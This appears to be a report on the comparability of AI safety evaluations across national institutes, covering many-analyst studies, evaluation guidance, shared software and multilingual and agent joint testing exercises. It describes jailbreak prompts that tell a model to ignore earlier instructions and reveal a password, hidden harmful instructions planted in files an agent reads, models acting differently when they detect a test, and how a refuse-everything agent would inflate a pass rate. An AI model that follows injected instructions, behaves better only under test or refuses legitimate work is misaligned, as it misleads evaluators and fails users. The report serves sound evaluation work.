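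Laboratories that follow the same procedure may still measure different things. *Improving Scale Equivalence by Increasing Access to Scale-Specific Information* argues that psychological questionnaires often measure something slightly different after translation, and that the spread of good translation practice has not solved this. The paper suggests that translators may often know too little about what the questionnaire is meant to measure. A translator of an AI safety test would likewise need to know why each request is dangerous. Otherwise a fluent translation could turn a request for a fraudulent letter into a request for an ordinary one.

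### Many analysts, one dataset

Organisers of multi-site experiments usually leave their partners little freedom in analysing the data. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018) tested what happens when analysts have that freedom. Twenty-nine teams used the same records to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their estimates.

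The disagreement was wider still in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their answers ranged from a large reduction to a large increase. The organisers recorded each team's choices and expected them to explain most of the spread, but the choices explained very little of it. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a similar 2025 study in epidemiology, 95% of the spread was unexplained.

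The teams may have disagreed because they were answering different questions. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, note that the football question could mean a simple statistical association or a causal claim about racial bias. Sociologists who reanalysed the football study found four readings of the question and blamed its vagueness for the spread in results. If they are right, clearer instructions would remove some of the apparent disagreement. AI institutes should take this seriously, because "Is this model safe?" is at least as vague as the question about referees.

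In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) gave each of 100 published studies to at least five analysts. They chose the studies by stratified random sampling to address the possible objection that organisers had picked unusually contentious questions. Thirty-four per cent of the new estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Conclusions were more stable. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. That share was nearly half for experiments and less than a third for observational studies. AI evaluations are experiments, so their results may be more stable than the football data suggest.

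Brain-imaging studies show where in an analysis teams can start to disagree. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on the same scans, and no two teams used the same procedure. Some reached different conclusions even though their maps of brain activity had been very similar at an earlier stage. When the organisers pooled the teams' results, however, they found substantial consensus about which regions were active. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), which used a different scanning method, at least 80% of 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the first dataset. The groups agreed less on hypotheses for which earlier research gave weak or inconsistent support.

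*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) is the most useful study for a network because it tested a remedy. In it, 146 teams estimated how a US programme for immigrants who had arrived as children affected their chances of working full time. The teams did the task three times. The first time, they could make almost every choice themselves. The second time, the organisers specified exactly which groups of people to compare. The third time, the organisers also supplied data they had already cleaned.

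The written specification did not bring the estimates closer together. The middle half of the estimates, weighted by precision, spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round and 4.0 in the second. The range narrowed to 2.4 only in the third round, when the teams received cleaned data. Just 20 to 25% of the teams had followed the specified definition of the affected group exactly. Many errors were small, such as including people who had arrived aged 16 when the limit was under 16. Four teams selected non-veterans where the instructions said veterans, probably because they misread a code in the data. Teams that followed the definition exactly were more likely to get estimates like those of the third round.

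Even the third round's improvement is uncertain, because the fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant. The effect on the data teams used is much clearer. The middle half of the sample sizes spanned 295,187 people in the first round, 29,144 in the second and practically none in the third. This gives AI institutes a strong reason to share prepared test files and working code along with the written protocol, and to check that everyone has used them before comparing results.

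Peer review did not reduce the disagreement in that study. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, got a similar result with 150 AI agents that tested six hypotheses about a financial market. Reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because they imitated those reports. Institutes in a joint exercise should therefore submit their results before they see anyone else's. Otherwise it will be unclear whether they agree because they measured the same thing or because they copied each other.

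The same experiment suggests a cheap way to find the analytical choices that matter. For one hypothesis, about trading volume, whether agents counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance between them. The whole experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. An AI network could have agents analyse its test results in hundreds of ways before the human teams agree on a plan. This would miss some choices, because the agents in the experiment tried a narrower set of methods than human teams had, and different model families tended to use different methods.

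The instructions given to AI agents can also influence their conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four models. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search hard for supporting evidence. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, even among analyses that passed an audit. A government with a stake in the answer could use this to manufacture support, so a network should require members to publish the instructions they give any AI analyst.

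If a network shares data without an analysis plan, its members will probably reach different conclusions even when nobody has made a mistake. Some of this variety is worth allowing, because pooling the results can reveal a consensus and a single plan can be wrong. But the members need to decide in advance which analysis will produce the score used for comparison, and label the rest as additional.

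### Applying these methods to AI models

AI evaluators have a large advantage over chemists because they can copy an open-weight model exactly and confirm that two files match by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. They don't need to test bottles for differences, and they never run out of sample. But Pape, Evertz and Schönherr's comparison of inference engines showed that identical files don't guarantee identical scores. An institute can't calculate a checksum for a closed model, so it has to trust the company's label.

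The lack of a reference value is a harder problem. Even for an arithmetic test with an answer key, there is no key for the score a particular model should get. Using the institutes' average as the assigned value has the weakness that Singapore's error illustrates, and there are too few institutes. If single results differ between institutes by a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent results has a standard error of σ/√n. Eurachem advises adjusting the z-score when the uncertainty of the assigned value exceeds 0.3σ. Staying below that limit takes 12 institutes, but the Network has only ten members. The adjusted score, z′, has √(σ² + u²) as its denominator, where u is the standard error of the assigned value. This adjustment makes the comparison fairer but less likely to catch a faulty institute.

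AI institutes could still borrow the chemists' method of making a sample to a known recipe. The organiser could write a simple program that imitates a chatbot and gives prepared answers to 200 requests, refusing exactly 120 of them. An institute that reported a refusal rate of 92% instead of 60% would know its scoring was faulty. Some of the prepared answers would have to contain an apology followed by the requested help, in order to catch the error in the invented fraud test. This would check the institute's software and annotators, but not whether the 200 requests were a good measure of willingness to assist fraud.

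A key comparison also depends on an object or material that stays stable while the institutes measure it, and ISO's standard requires the organisers of proficiency tests to check for stability. Closed AI models may not stay stable, because developers can update or withdraw them. Institutes that test a closed model in different months may then be measuring different models, and they cannot retest the earlier version to settle a disagreement. A network can reduce the problem by testing closed models within the same few days and by including one archived open-weight model in every round. Because the archived model stays the same, any change in its score must come from the institutes' methods or from chance.

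Unlike water samples, test items can also leak into the text on which developers train a model, so the model may learn the answers. In early runs, Bertran and colleagues saw some agents recall the published findings of the football study instead of analysing the data they were given. Comparing institutes' results would not reveal a leak, since all of them would share the error. Keeping items secret gives some protection but makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. Using new items in every round would also help, though the organisers would have to show that each set was as difficult as the last.

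Finally, a model may behave differently when its prompt looks like a test. Psychologists face a similar problem when participants guess the purpose of an experiment and change how they act. If institutes use different prompts, their results may disagree because some prompts look more like tests than others. If they all use the same prompt and the model detects that it is a test, they could all get excellent z-scores by agreeing closely on a refusal rate that ordinary users would never see.

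## Shared protocols and software

Institutes that want comparable results can try to remove differences in method before testing by agreeing on a written protocol, using the same software, or leaving the whole test to one organisation. The study of 146 economics teams shows the risk of relying on a written protocol alone.

The Network started with written guidance. Its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explains the process to outside testers step by step.

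### The steps of the guide

Suppose an institute wants to know how well two models find security flaws in software. Under the guide, it first writes down its purpose, since comparing products and estimating the risk of crime require different tests. It then defines the construct, which is the ability it wants to measure. "Good at cybersecurity" is too vague, but "finds and explains the flaw in a program of under a hundred lines" is precise enough to guide the choice of test and makes clear that the result won't apply to attacks on live systems. Finding a flaw and explaining it are different skills, so the institute should measure them separately.

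The institute next surveys existing tests and checks the promising ones. Its staff read the questions where they can, record what each test is supposed to measure and look for signs that models saw the answers in training. They reject saturated tests, whose scores no longer distinguish the best models. They also run a power analysis to check whether the test has enough questions. If two models score about 70% on 200 questions, the true gap has to be about 13 points for the institute to have an 80% chance of detecting it, unless it compares the models question by question.

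The Network warns that automated scoring can lead testers to measure abilities that a machine can easily mark rather than the ones they care about. A program can check whether a model named the faulty line, but can't easily assess whether the explanation would help an engineer. An institute that automates scoring should compare a representative sample of the automated marks with human marks.

The institute then writes the protocol, which fixes the questions, the prompt format, the model's settings and the scoring. If it wants to know what a model can do at its best, it also has to plan the elicitation. This is where the guide is most specific. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

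- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over and which alone produces the reported score.

Using separate questions for tuning and reporting prevents testers from mistaking a lucky prompt for a better one. If the scores of twenty equally good prompts differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will overstate that prompt's performance by almost 4 points on average. Scoring the chosen prompt on new questions removes this bias. The Network describes tuning and reporting on the same questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

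But the split makes the final score much less precise. Of 200 questions, an institute might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for evaluation. For a model that scores 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points on 46 questions, compared with about 6 on all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

The split can also make institutes' results less comparable. Under the guide, evaluators should make and document their own split when a test has no ready-made one. If two institutes follow the guide and each draw 46 of the 200 questions at random, their scores for the same model will typically differ by about 8 points, even if the model gives the same answer to each question every time. A network can avoid this by agreeing on one split before anyone starts tuning.

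For the run itself, the guide asks evaluators to record the supplier, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also run each question several times. Where a judge model does the marking, they can use several judges or correct the judge's average error with a technique called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (human score − judge's score on the checked answers)

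If a judge passes 78% of 1,000 answers, and on a random 100 of them it passes 80% while human annotators pass 71%, the corrected score is 78 + (71 − 80), or 69%. The correction has its own sampling error and depends on the human marks being right.

Evaluators should give each version of the code a number, such as 1.0.0. The first digit changes when the design changes, the second for additions or adjustments to the test, and the third for bug fixes. Even a bug fix can move a score by several points, as Singapore's fix did in the 2024 pilot. Institutes should therefore compare scores only when they come from the same version of the code, with all three digits matching.

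Evaluators should also keep complete logs of what the model received and wrote and how the judge marked it, along with the exact version of the code. The guide recommends small trial runs before the full one, then reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. The transcripts may show that the model misunderstood the instructions, refused without saying so plainly or looked up the answers online. If the model mentions that it may be in a test, evaluators should report that too, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

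One debugging step is weak. To detect a faulty copy of a model, evaluators should check that results on the exploratory set roughly match the developer's published scores or other published results. With five questions and a true score of 80%, the standard error is 18 points, so this check would catch a complete breakdown but miss most smaller faults. It could also bias results towards the developer's score if teams look for bugs only when their own score differs from it.

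The guide's advice on uncertainty is also incomplete. Evaluators should report standard errors or confidence intervals, but the guide does not specify which sources of error these must cover. Britain's ± 0.4 on the pilot's reading test would have met this requirement, although it did not include variation from the choice of prompt.

Preregistration appears only in the guide's glossary, which describes it as best practice. It means writing, reviewing and approving the planned experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before setting up the model. It deserves its own step in the guide, because an institute that waits for the results before deciding whether to count one attempt or the best of five can pick the score it prefers. Institutes can't preregister the final prompt, because they find it by tuning, but they can preregister the split, the scoring rule, the number of prompts they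 will try and how they will combine repeated attempts.

### Same scoring, different prompts

The guide's central distinction is between marking answers and producing them. Evaluators should mark every model's answers with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but they may vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

In a hypothetical example, two models take a test that asks them to find security flaws in code. A lenient scoring rule accepts an answer that names the faulty line, while a strict rule also requires a correct explanation.

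| Model | Shared prompt, lenient rule | Own tuned prompt, lenient rule | Own tuned prompt, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 72% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 75% | 64% |

Model A scores 15 points higher than model B with the shared prompt, but 3 points lower with tuned prompts. Both comparisons are legitimate. A company that will use this exact shared prompt should choose A, while a government worried about skilled attackers should take B at least as seriously, because an attacker will also tune the prompt. Comparing the models is not legitimate for any purpose, however, if one institute marks A by the lenient rule and another marks B by the strict one. A then appears to win by 72% to 64%, although B wins under either rule if both institutes use the same one.

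However, tuning prompts brings back the institute effect. If one team spends three weeks on model B and reaches 75%, and another spends two days and reaches 66%, the 9-point gap reflects the effort of the staff. The Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they kept or dropped it, which would help to explain such a gap, but it doesn't set a common budget for the work. A joint test could do so by giving every institute the same number of staff hours, prompts and tokens for each model. The institutes would then share a procedure for finding prompts without having to share the prompts themselves, though a more skilled team would still find better prompts in the same hours.

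Scoring can also drift. The guide allows evaluators to refine a rubric after seeing early answers, which is sensible for open-ended tasks. But if each institute refines its own rubric, they will mark by different rules. Someone has to collect the changes, settle on a final rubric and re-mark all the answers with it.

### How much of safety testing the guide covers

The guide doesn't cover red-teaming or other tests of safeguards, even automated tests of whether a model refuses. It also excludes propensity evaluations (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), human uplift studies (trials of how much a model helps people with a task), assessments that need specialists, and "open-world" evaluations. It leaves out agents, though the Network says many of the same practices apply to them. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results.

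Much of what remains is capability testing, which checks whether a model can answer a set of questions. That matters for safety, because a model that knows nothing about pathogens can't teach anyone to grow them. But the guide doesn't cover the invented test of 200 fraud requests, which is a typical safety test. It also doesn't cover whether an attacker could get past the refusals, whether a novice would do better with the model's help than without it, or whether a model would deceive its users. The Network's later joint exercises went beyond the guide's scope too, dealing with agents and with safeguards in many languages.

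Starting with automated tests, the easiest kind, is still defensible. They are easy to repeat, new evaluators are likely to begin with them, and habits such as keeping logs and versioning code carry over to other tests. But a government may treat compliance with the guide as proof of a sound safety evaluation, when the guide does not cover most of the evidence such an evaluation needs.

Other organisations are starting to fill the gaps. On 24 November 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments by 22 February on a draft about uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term now in the name of NIST's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

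For a small institute, the guide's most serious gap is that it calls for repeated runs, human checks, tuning and transcript reading without saying which to do first on a limited budget. Tuning alone can use up the budget. Trying 20 prompts on 150 tuning questions, three times each, takes 9,000 answers per model, while the final evaluation on 46 questions takes 138. The Network also doesn't say whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

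France's institute has since published advice on this, which UK AISI summarised in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators first work out who will use the result, for what decision, and which findings would change that decision. They should then begin with light tests and go deeper only if those show something. This is a good way to choose a topic, but it doesn't settle whether to spend the last of the budget on human marking or on more questions. Defining the construct, recording the settings and saving the logs cost little, so even the smallest institute can do all three in full.

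### San Diego and the NIST draft

The guide developed from the Network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego. In February 2026, UK AISI published eight points of agreement and five open questions from that meeting. Most of the agreed points reappear in the guide, including clear objectives, repeatable methods, quality checks and stated uncertainty.

In San Diego, the members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, but the guide has no steps for doing so. They also agreed that report templates are an effective way to make evaluations transparent, but not on how flexible the templates should be. The guide doesn't include a template. A common one might have improved comparability more than several pages of advice, because readers would notice if a field such as "supplier" or "token limit" was left blank.

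Besides templates and priorities, the open questions were whether evaluations should use risk models (accounts of how the measured property could lead to harm), which information evaluators should share, and how to test whole AI systems. By July, members had published papers on three of these five questions. France wrote about priorities, Canada about sharing information, and Singapore about testing whole systems. Each paper gives one institute's view, so the Network as a whole hasn't settled any of the questions.

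The guide repeatedly refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, an American document on the same kind of test, for detail. NIST released it for comment on 30 January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on 31 March. The Network's July guide cites the initial public draft, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version since. The international guidance therefore relies for detail on a document that one member, the United States, can still change.

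The American draft goes further by devoting a third of its structure to analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators not to generalise beyond what a test covers. The draft also notes that automated tests work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable, and less well when tasks are subjective or involve people. Those limits match several of the Network's exclusions.

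Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft pays too little attention to reliability. The researchers drew on more than 500 test runs with 14 leading models and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

A single run can't show whether an agent is consistent. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time on 100 tasks, but one always solves the same 70 tasks while the other has a 70% chance on every task. After one run their scores look about the same, but after five runs the first has solved 70 tasks every time and the second only about 17. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it could fail any of them. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.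 The NIST draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Network's guide tells evaluators to repeat each question, but it too bases the number of repeats on the budget.

The comment also quotes a caution from the draft, directly relevant to networks, that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment. NIST has tried Keller and colleagues' more refined statistical models on 22 leading AI models and three tests, and reports that in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Even these statistical models can't detect an institute effect from one institute's results.

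NIST is also developing guidance for tailored rather than uniform evaluations. In August 2026 it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals. This could help a hospital test a particular product in its own wards, but two organisations that use the method well may end up with tests that are not comparable.

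### Inspect and Moonshot

Shared software turns some written rules into code that everyone runs. The Network's guide recommends two free packages, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both include many public tests. They send questions to the model, handle errors and record the results, so each institute doesn't have to write its own code for these tasks and risk adding its own mistakes.

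An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of questions, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Moonshot similarly combines questions, a prompt template and a scoring method into a "recipe". Because the parts are separate, as the guide calls for, an institute can change the prompt without changing the scoring.

This structure also lets a network correct scores after a test. If every institute keeps its logs, one institute can rescore everyone's saved answers with a single scorer. This removes the differences caused by scoring and leaves those caused by how the institutes produced the answers. A common log format would also have sped up the pilot teams' debugging.

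Shared software can't make the rest of the test uniform. Two institutes can run the same Inspect file but use copies of the model from different suppliers, different inference engines or different judge models. They can leave different default settings in place or put different amounts of work into the prompt. Software also can't verify whether a question measures what its author intended.

If every institute uses the same package, they all share its bugs and can agree on a wrong score. This is a reason to keep both Inspect and Moonshot. A network could run a test in one and repeat a small part of it in the other, with the same questions, model copy and settings. If the scores on that part differ, at least one package needs fixing.

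### One test run by one organisation

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, avoids most of these problems with AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. One organisation supplies the prompts, keeps some of them secret, collects the answers and has the same set of judge models mark them all. Each chatbot receives a grade from poor to excellent, and the grades are comparable because every chatbot goes through the same procedure. Much of the test concerns what a model should refuse, which the Network's guide excludes.

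NIST runs a similar arrangement, the AI Technology Evaluation. Wilson (2026) reported that developers can volunteer their models for tests on blind (previously unseen) data, and that NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

A central test is better when the main aim is to rank many models by one standard. It is poor at finding faults in that standard, because outsiders who can't see the secret prompts will struggle to prove that the judges made a mistake. The organiser can reduce this problem by letting one or two independent institutes repeat part of the test in confidence. The results would remain almost as comparable, but the organiser would still decide which hazards to test and what counts as a safe answer.

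### Evidence that institutes follow the guidance

There is little evidence so far. The best example is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test from the same month as the guide. The two institutes compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They published the success rates with 95% confidence intervals, an improvement on the pilot's unexplained ± values.

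This fits the advice on uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the guide changed anyone's behaviour. Both institutes helped to develop the guidance, and they might have reported intervals without it. A better test would be whether institutes that had little part in writing the guide now name their suppliers, keep separate evaluation sets and save their judges' logs. Batzner and colleagues found that few published results name the service that ran the model, so an improvement there would be easy to see. The Network could measure any change by checking its members' reports from before and after July 2026 against a short list of the guide's requirements.

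## Testing safety in many languages with central runs and local scoring

The Network's guide has no steps for testing models in different languages and leaves out tests of refusals, though members had already tried both in two joint exercises in 2025. In each exercise, Singapore's institute ran the models, while institutes with native speakers translated the prompts, marked the answers and explained the results.

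This division of labour lets an institute take part without its own computing power. It also removes most of the differences that caused problems in the 2024 pilot, because one team uses one copy of each model, one set of settings and one software package, Moonshot. If a model then seems less safe in Telugu than in English, the cause should be the model, the translation or the people who marked the answers. The exercises show how hard it is to tell which. The problems with the method remain, though the models and their scores are long out of date.

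### The multilingual exercise

The first exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) published a short account in Paris that February, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results.

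The complete test had 699 prompts per language. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, the MLCommons test of hazardous requests, and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Another 48, from the Japanese dataset AnswerCarefully, asked for private or sensitive information. The remaining 251 were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards), for example by telling it to ignore earlier instructions and reveal a password. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, often by correcting a machine translation.

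Singapore collected the answers, and a third model judged whether each one was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An answer can be acceptable without being a refusal, for example if someone asks about pirating music and the answer suggests legal ways to get it. Native speakers then judged the same two things using Singapore's annotation guide. If their verdict differed from the model's, theirs counted.

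On average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Both models scored within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. Their safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and, in most languages, strongest on intellectual property. On privacy, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language.

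The Korean team produced the clearest evidence of a language gap because it compared the answers prompt by prompt. In 127 cases, a jailbreak worked on a model in only one of the two languages, Korean in 98 cases and English in 29. That split is about six standard errors from an even one, so chance can't explain it, although a flaw in the translation might.

Not every language had the same test. The Farsi team used 248 prompts and the Cantonese team 148, and neither included the jailbreaking set. The judge and the annotators disagreed most about jailbreaking in every non-English language tested on it, so their agreement in Farsi and Cantonese probably looks higher than it would have on the full test.

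### How much the judge missed

The discrepancy rate, the share of cases in which the judge and a human gave different verdicts, was 18.9% for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin, 8.9% for Farsi, 8.3% for French and 6.7% for Korean. For the other four languages it was no more than 5%.

These figures don't separate the two questions the judge answered. The French team found that the judge and annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases. On AILuminate and AnswerCarefully, they disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases. Much of the French discrepancy may therefore concern whether a harmless answer counts as a refusal, which matters far less than the judge accepting a harmful answer.

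The Japanese team published full counts for the AILuminate prompts. Adding up its figures for the two models gives 800 answers:

| | Humans: acceptable | Humans: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 689 | 59 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 52 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on acceptability in 741 cases, or 92.6%, but it missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers, more than half. Because most answers were acceptable, a judge that approved everything would still have agreed with the annotators 86% of the time. The two models would have scored 90% and 97% on the judge's marks alone, compared with 80% and 92.5% on the annotators' marks.

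The judge flagged 52 of the 111 answers that annotators found harmful and raised no false alarms. The Japanese team considered it promising as a screening tool, but annotators who read only the flagged answers would have missed the other 59 harmful ones. These counts may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the annotators could see its verdicts and the models' names while they worked, which may have drawn them towards agreement. In the second exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet.

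The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often because an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content. In one case, a user claimed to have a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model listed the practical requirements and some legal cautions. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the annotator rejected it because it gave enough detail to help the user.

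### The reruns in Japan and Australia

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, using the same settings but slightly different inference environments (the software and hardware that produce the answers). These reruns were the exercise's most direct check on reproducibility. But Vij and colleagues did not compare either rerun with Singapore's results, so readers can't tell how well the institutes agreed.

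The Japanese team reported that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. If the results in the two languages were independent, the first gap would be about nine standard errors and the second about two and a half. The gaps are good evidence that the prompts worked better in Japanese, but they don't show whether Tokyo and Singapore would get the same score.

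Only a rough comparison is possible. In the main results, at least one model gave acceptable answers to about half of the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The Japanese team's figures imply a rate of 36% for its more vulnerable model. Chance would rarely produce a 14-point gap on 251 prompts, but humans scored the main results, while the Japanese team used automated scoring for its own run. The gap could come from the scoring, the inference environment or both.

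For Mandarin, the Australian team reported that 65% of one model's answers to the jailbreaking prompts and 67% of the other's were acceptable, but did not state whether the answers came from its own run or Singapore's. Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice and found the results "sufficiently consistent", but published no figures to show this. The institutes could fill both gaps by counting, as the Korean team did, how many prompts got the same verdict in both runs and how many changed.

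### The agent exercise

In July 2025, the Network used the same design to test AI agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leakage of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on hacking skills. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. The Network added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The agents were Model A, a large closed model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one. Models C and D acted as judges. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues note that Singapore ran them on its own platform.

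Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. Judge C disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 36% of cases and judge D in 23 to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement of about 23% for judge C and 28% for judge D. These disagreement rates are higher than in the first exercise, but the models, tasks and languages had also changed.

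With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. Model A passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.0² + 4.0²), or about 5.7 points, and the 9.7-point gap would be only 1.7 standard errors.

But the tasks were the same in both languages, so a paired comparison is fairer, and the Korean team published the counts needed to make one. Across both agents, 62 cases passed in both English and Korean, 118 failed in both, 50 passed only in English and 9 passed only in Korean. The 41-case difference, out of 59 cases where the verdict changed, is more than five standard errors. If verdicts changed as often between English and Farsi as between English and Korean, on about a quarter of the tasks, the Farsi gap would be about 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.7. The Korean gap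 is therefore well supported, and the Farsi gap is probably real.

### One pass rate for three kinds of task

Even a precise pass rate would be hard to interpret, because "pass" had three meanings. In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. In 38, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a harmful instruction, and the agent passed by not following it. In the remaining 25, the request was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The agent passed these by finishing the job safely or asking for clarification.

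An agent that refused every request would pass all 93 harmful tasks and fail the rest. It would score 60%, higher than either real agent scored in any language, so a government that chose agents by this score would choose the one that refuses everything.

The total can also make a poor judge look perfect. The Japanese team compared its own marks with those of one judge model. Converted into numbers of tasks, its percentages for the better agent in English are:

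| Type of task | Tasks | Passes, Japanese annotators | Passes, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, hidden harmful instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request, easy to mishandle | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge and the annotators gave the same overall pass rate, 56.4%. But the judge passed 15 more of the harmful requests and 15 fewer of the tasks with hidden instructions, so they disagreed on at least 30 tasks. A network that compared only the totals would have concluded that it needed no human annotators.

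Some of the judges' mistakes were avoidable. Under their prompt, they had to decide whether each task was harmful, and they sometimes got this wrong. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The organisers already knew which tasks were harmful, so the French team wrote a prompt that left out this step. The team tried it only as a proof of concept, but any network could adopt the idea at no cost.

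### Three English scores for one model

The report's language chapters give three different English pass rates for Model A: 57.1% in the Farsi chapter, 60% in the French and 59.53% in the Korean. Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the arithmetic suggests a likely cause.

The Mandarin chapter breaks the English result down by type of task, and its percentages correspond to 89 passes out of 156, or 57.1%. The French chapter gives the same percentages for most of these types, so the French team seems to have started from the same verdicts and calculated the total differently.

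The teams probably differed in how they treated cases marked "NA". Annotators used this label when they couldn't assess an agent's safety, for instance because the agent had failed for technical reasons. The exercise's formula divides passes by all tasks, so every NA lowers the pass rate. The Korean team appears to have left these cases out of the total. It reported pass rates for Model B in Korean of 22.41% on fraud and 18.37% on leakage. No whole number of passes out of the full 77 and 79 tasks gives those percentages, but 13 out of 58 and 9 out of 49 do. The team's overall figure, 20.39%, is the simple average of the two rates. Under the exercise's formula, the same 22 passes out of 156 tasks give 14.1%, which matches the lowest score in the main results.

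If six leakage cases were NA, the same method would put Model A at 59.5% in English, in line with both the Korean and the French chapters. But it can't explain the Korean chapter's figure of 23.98% for Model B in English, because it gives at least 24.6% when applied to the Mandarin chapter's counts. The teams may also have used different verdicts. The Japanese team, which marked the English answers itself, passed Model B on 28% of the 25 harmless but easily mishandled tasks, while the Mandarin chapter gives 12%, a difference of four tasks.

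How NA cases are scored matters most for weak models. Model B had 49 of them in Korean, almost a third of the tasks. Counting them as failures treats an agent that can't work the tools as unsafe, while leaving them out judges it only on the tasks it managed. Some annotators also used the NA label more readily than others. If every team had published its counts of passes, failures and NAs, readers could have recalculated all the scores by one rule.

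### Translation, code and local law

A small change of wording can change what a test measures. The Malay version of an English prompt to "forge" someone's handwriting used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Adapting a task to local life has a similar effect. For the agent exercise, the Hindi translators replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise. This made the task more realistic in Hindi but less like the one in Kiswahili.

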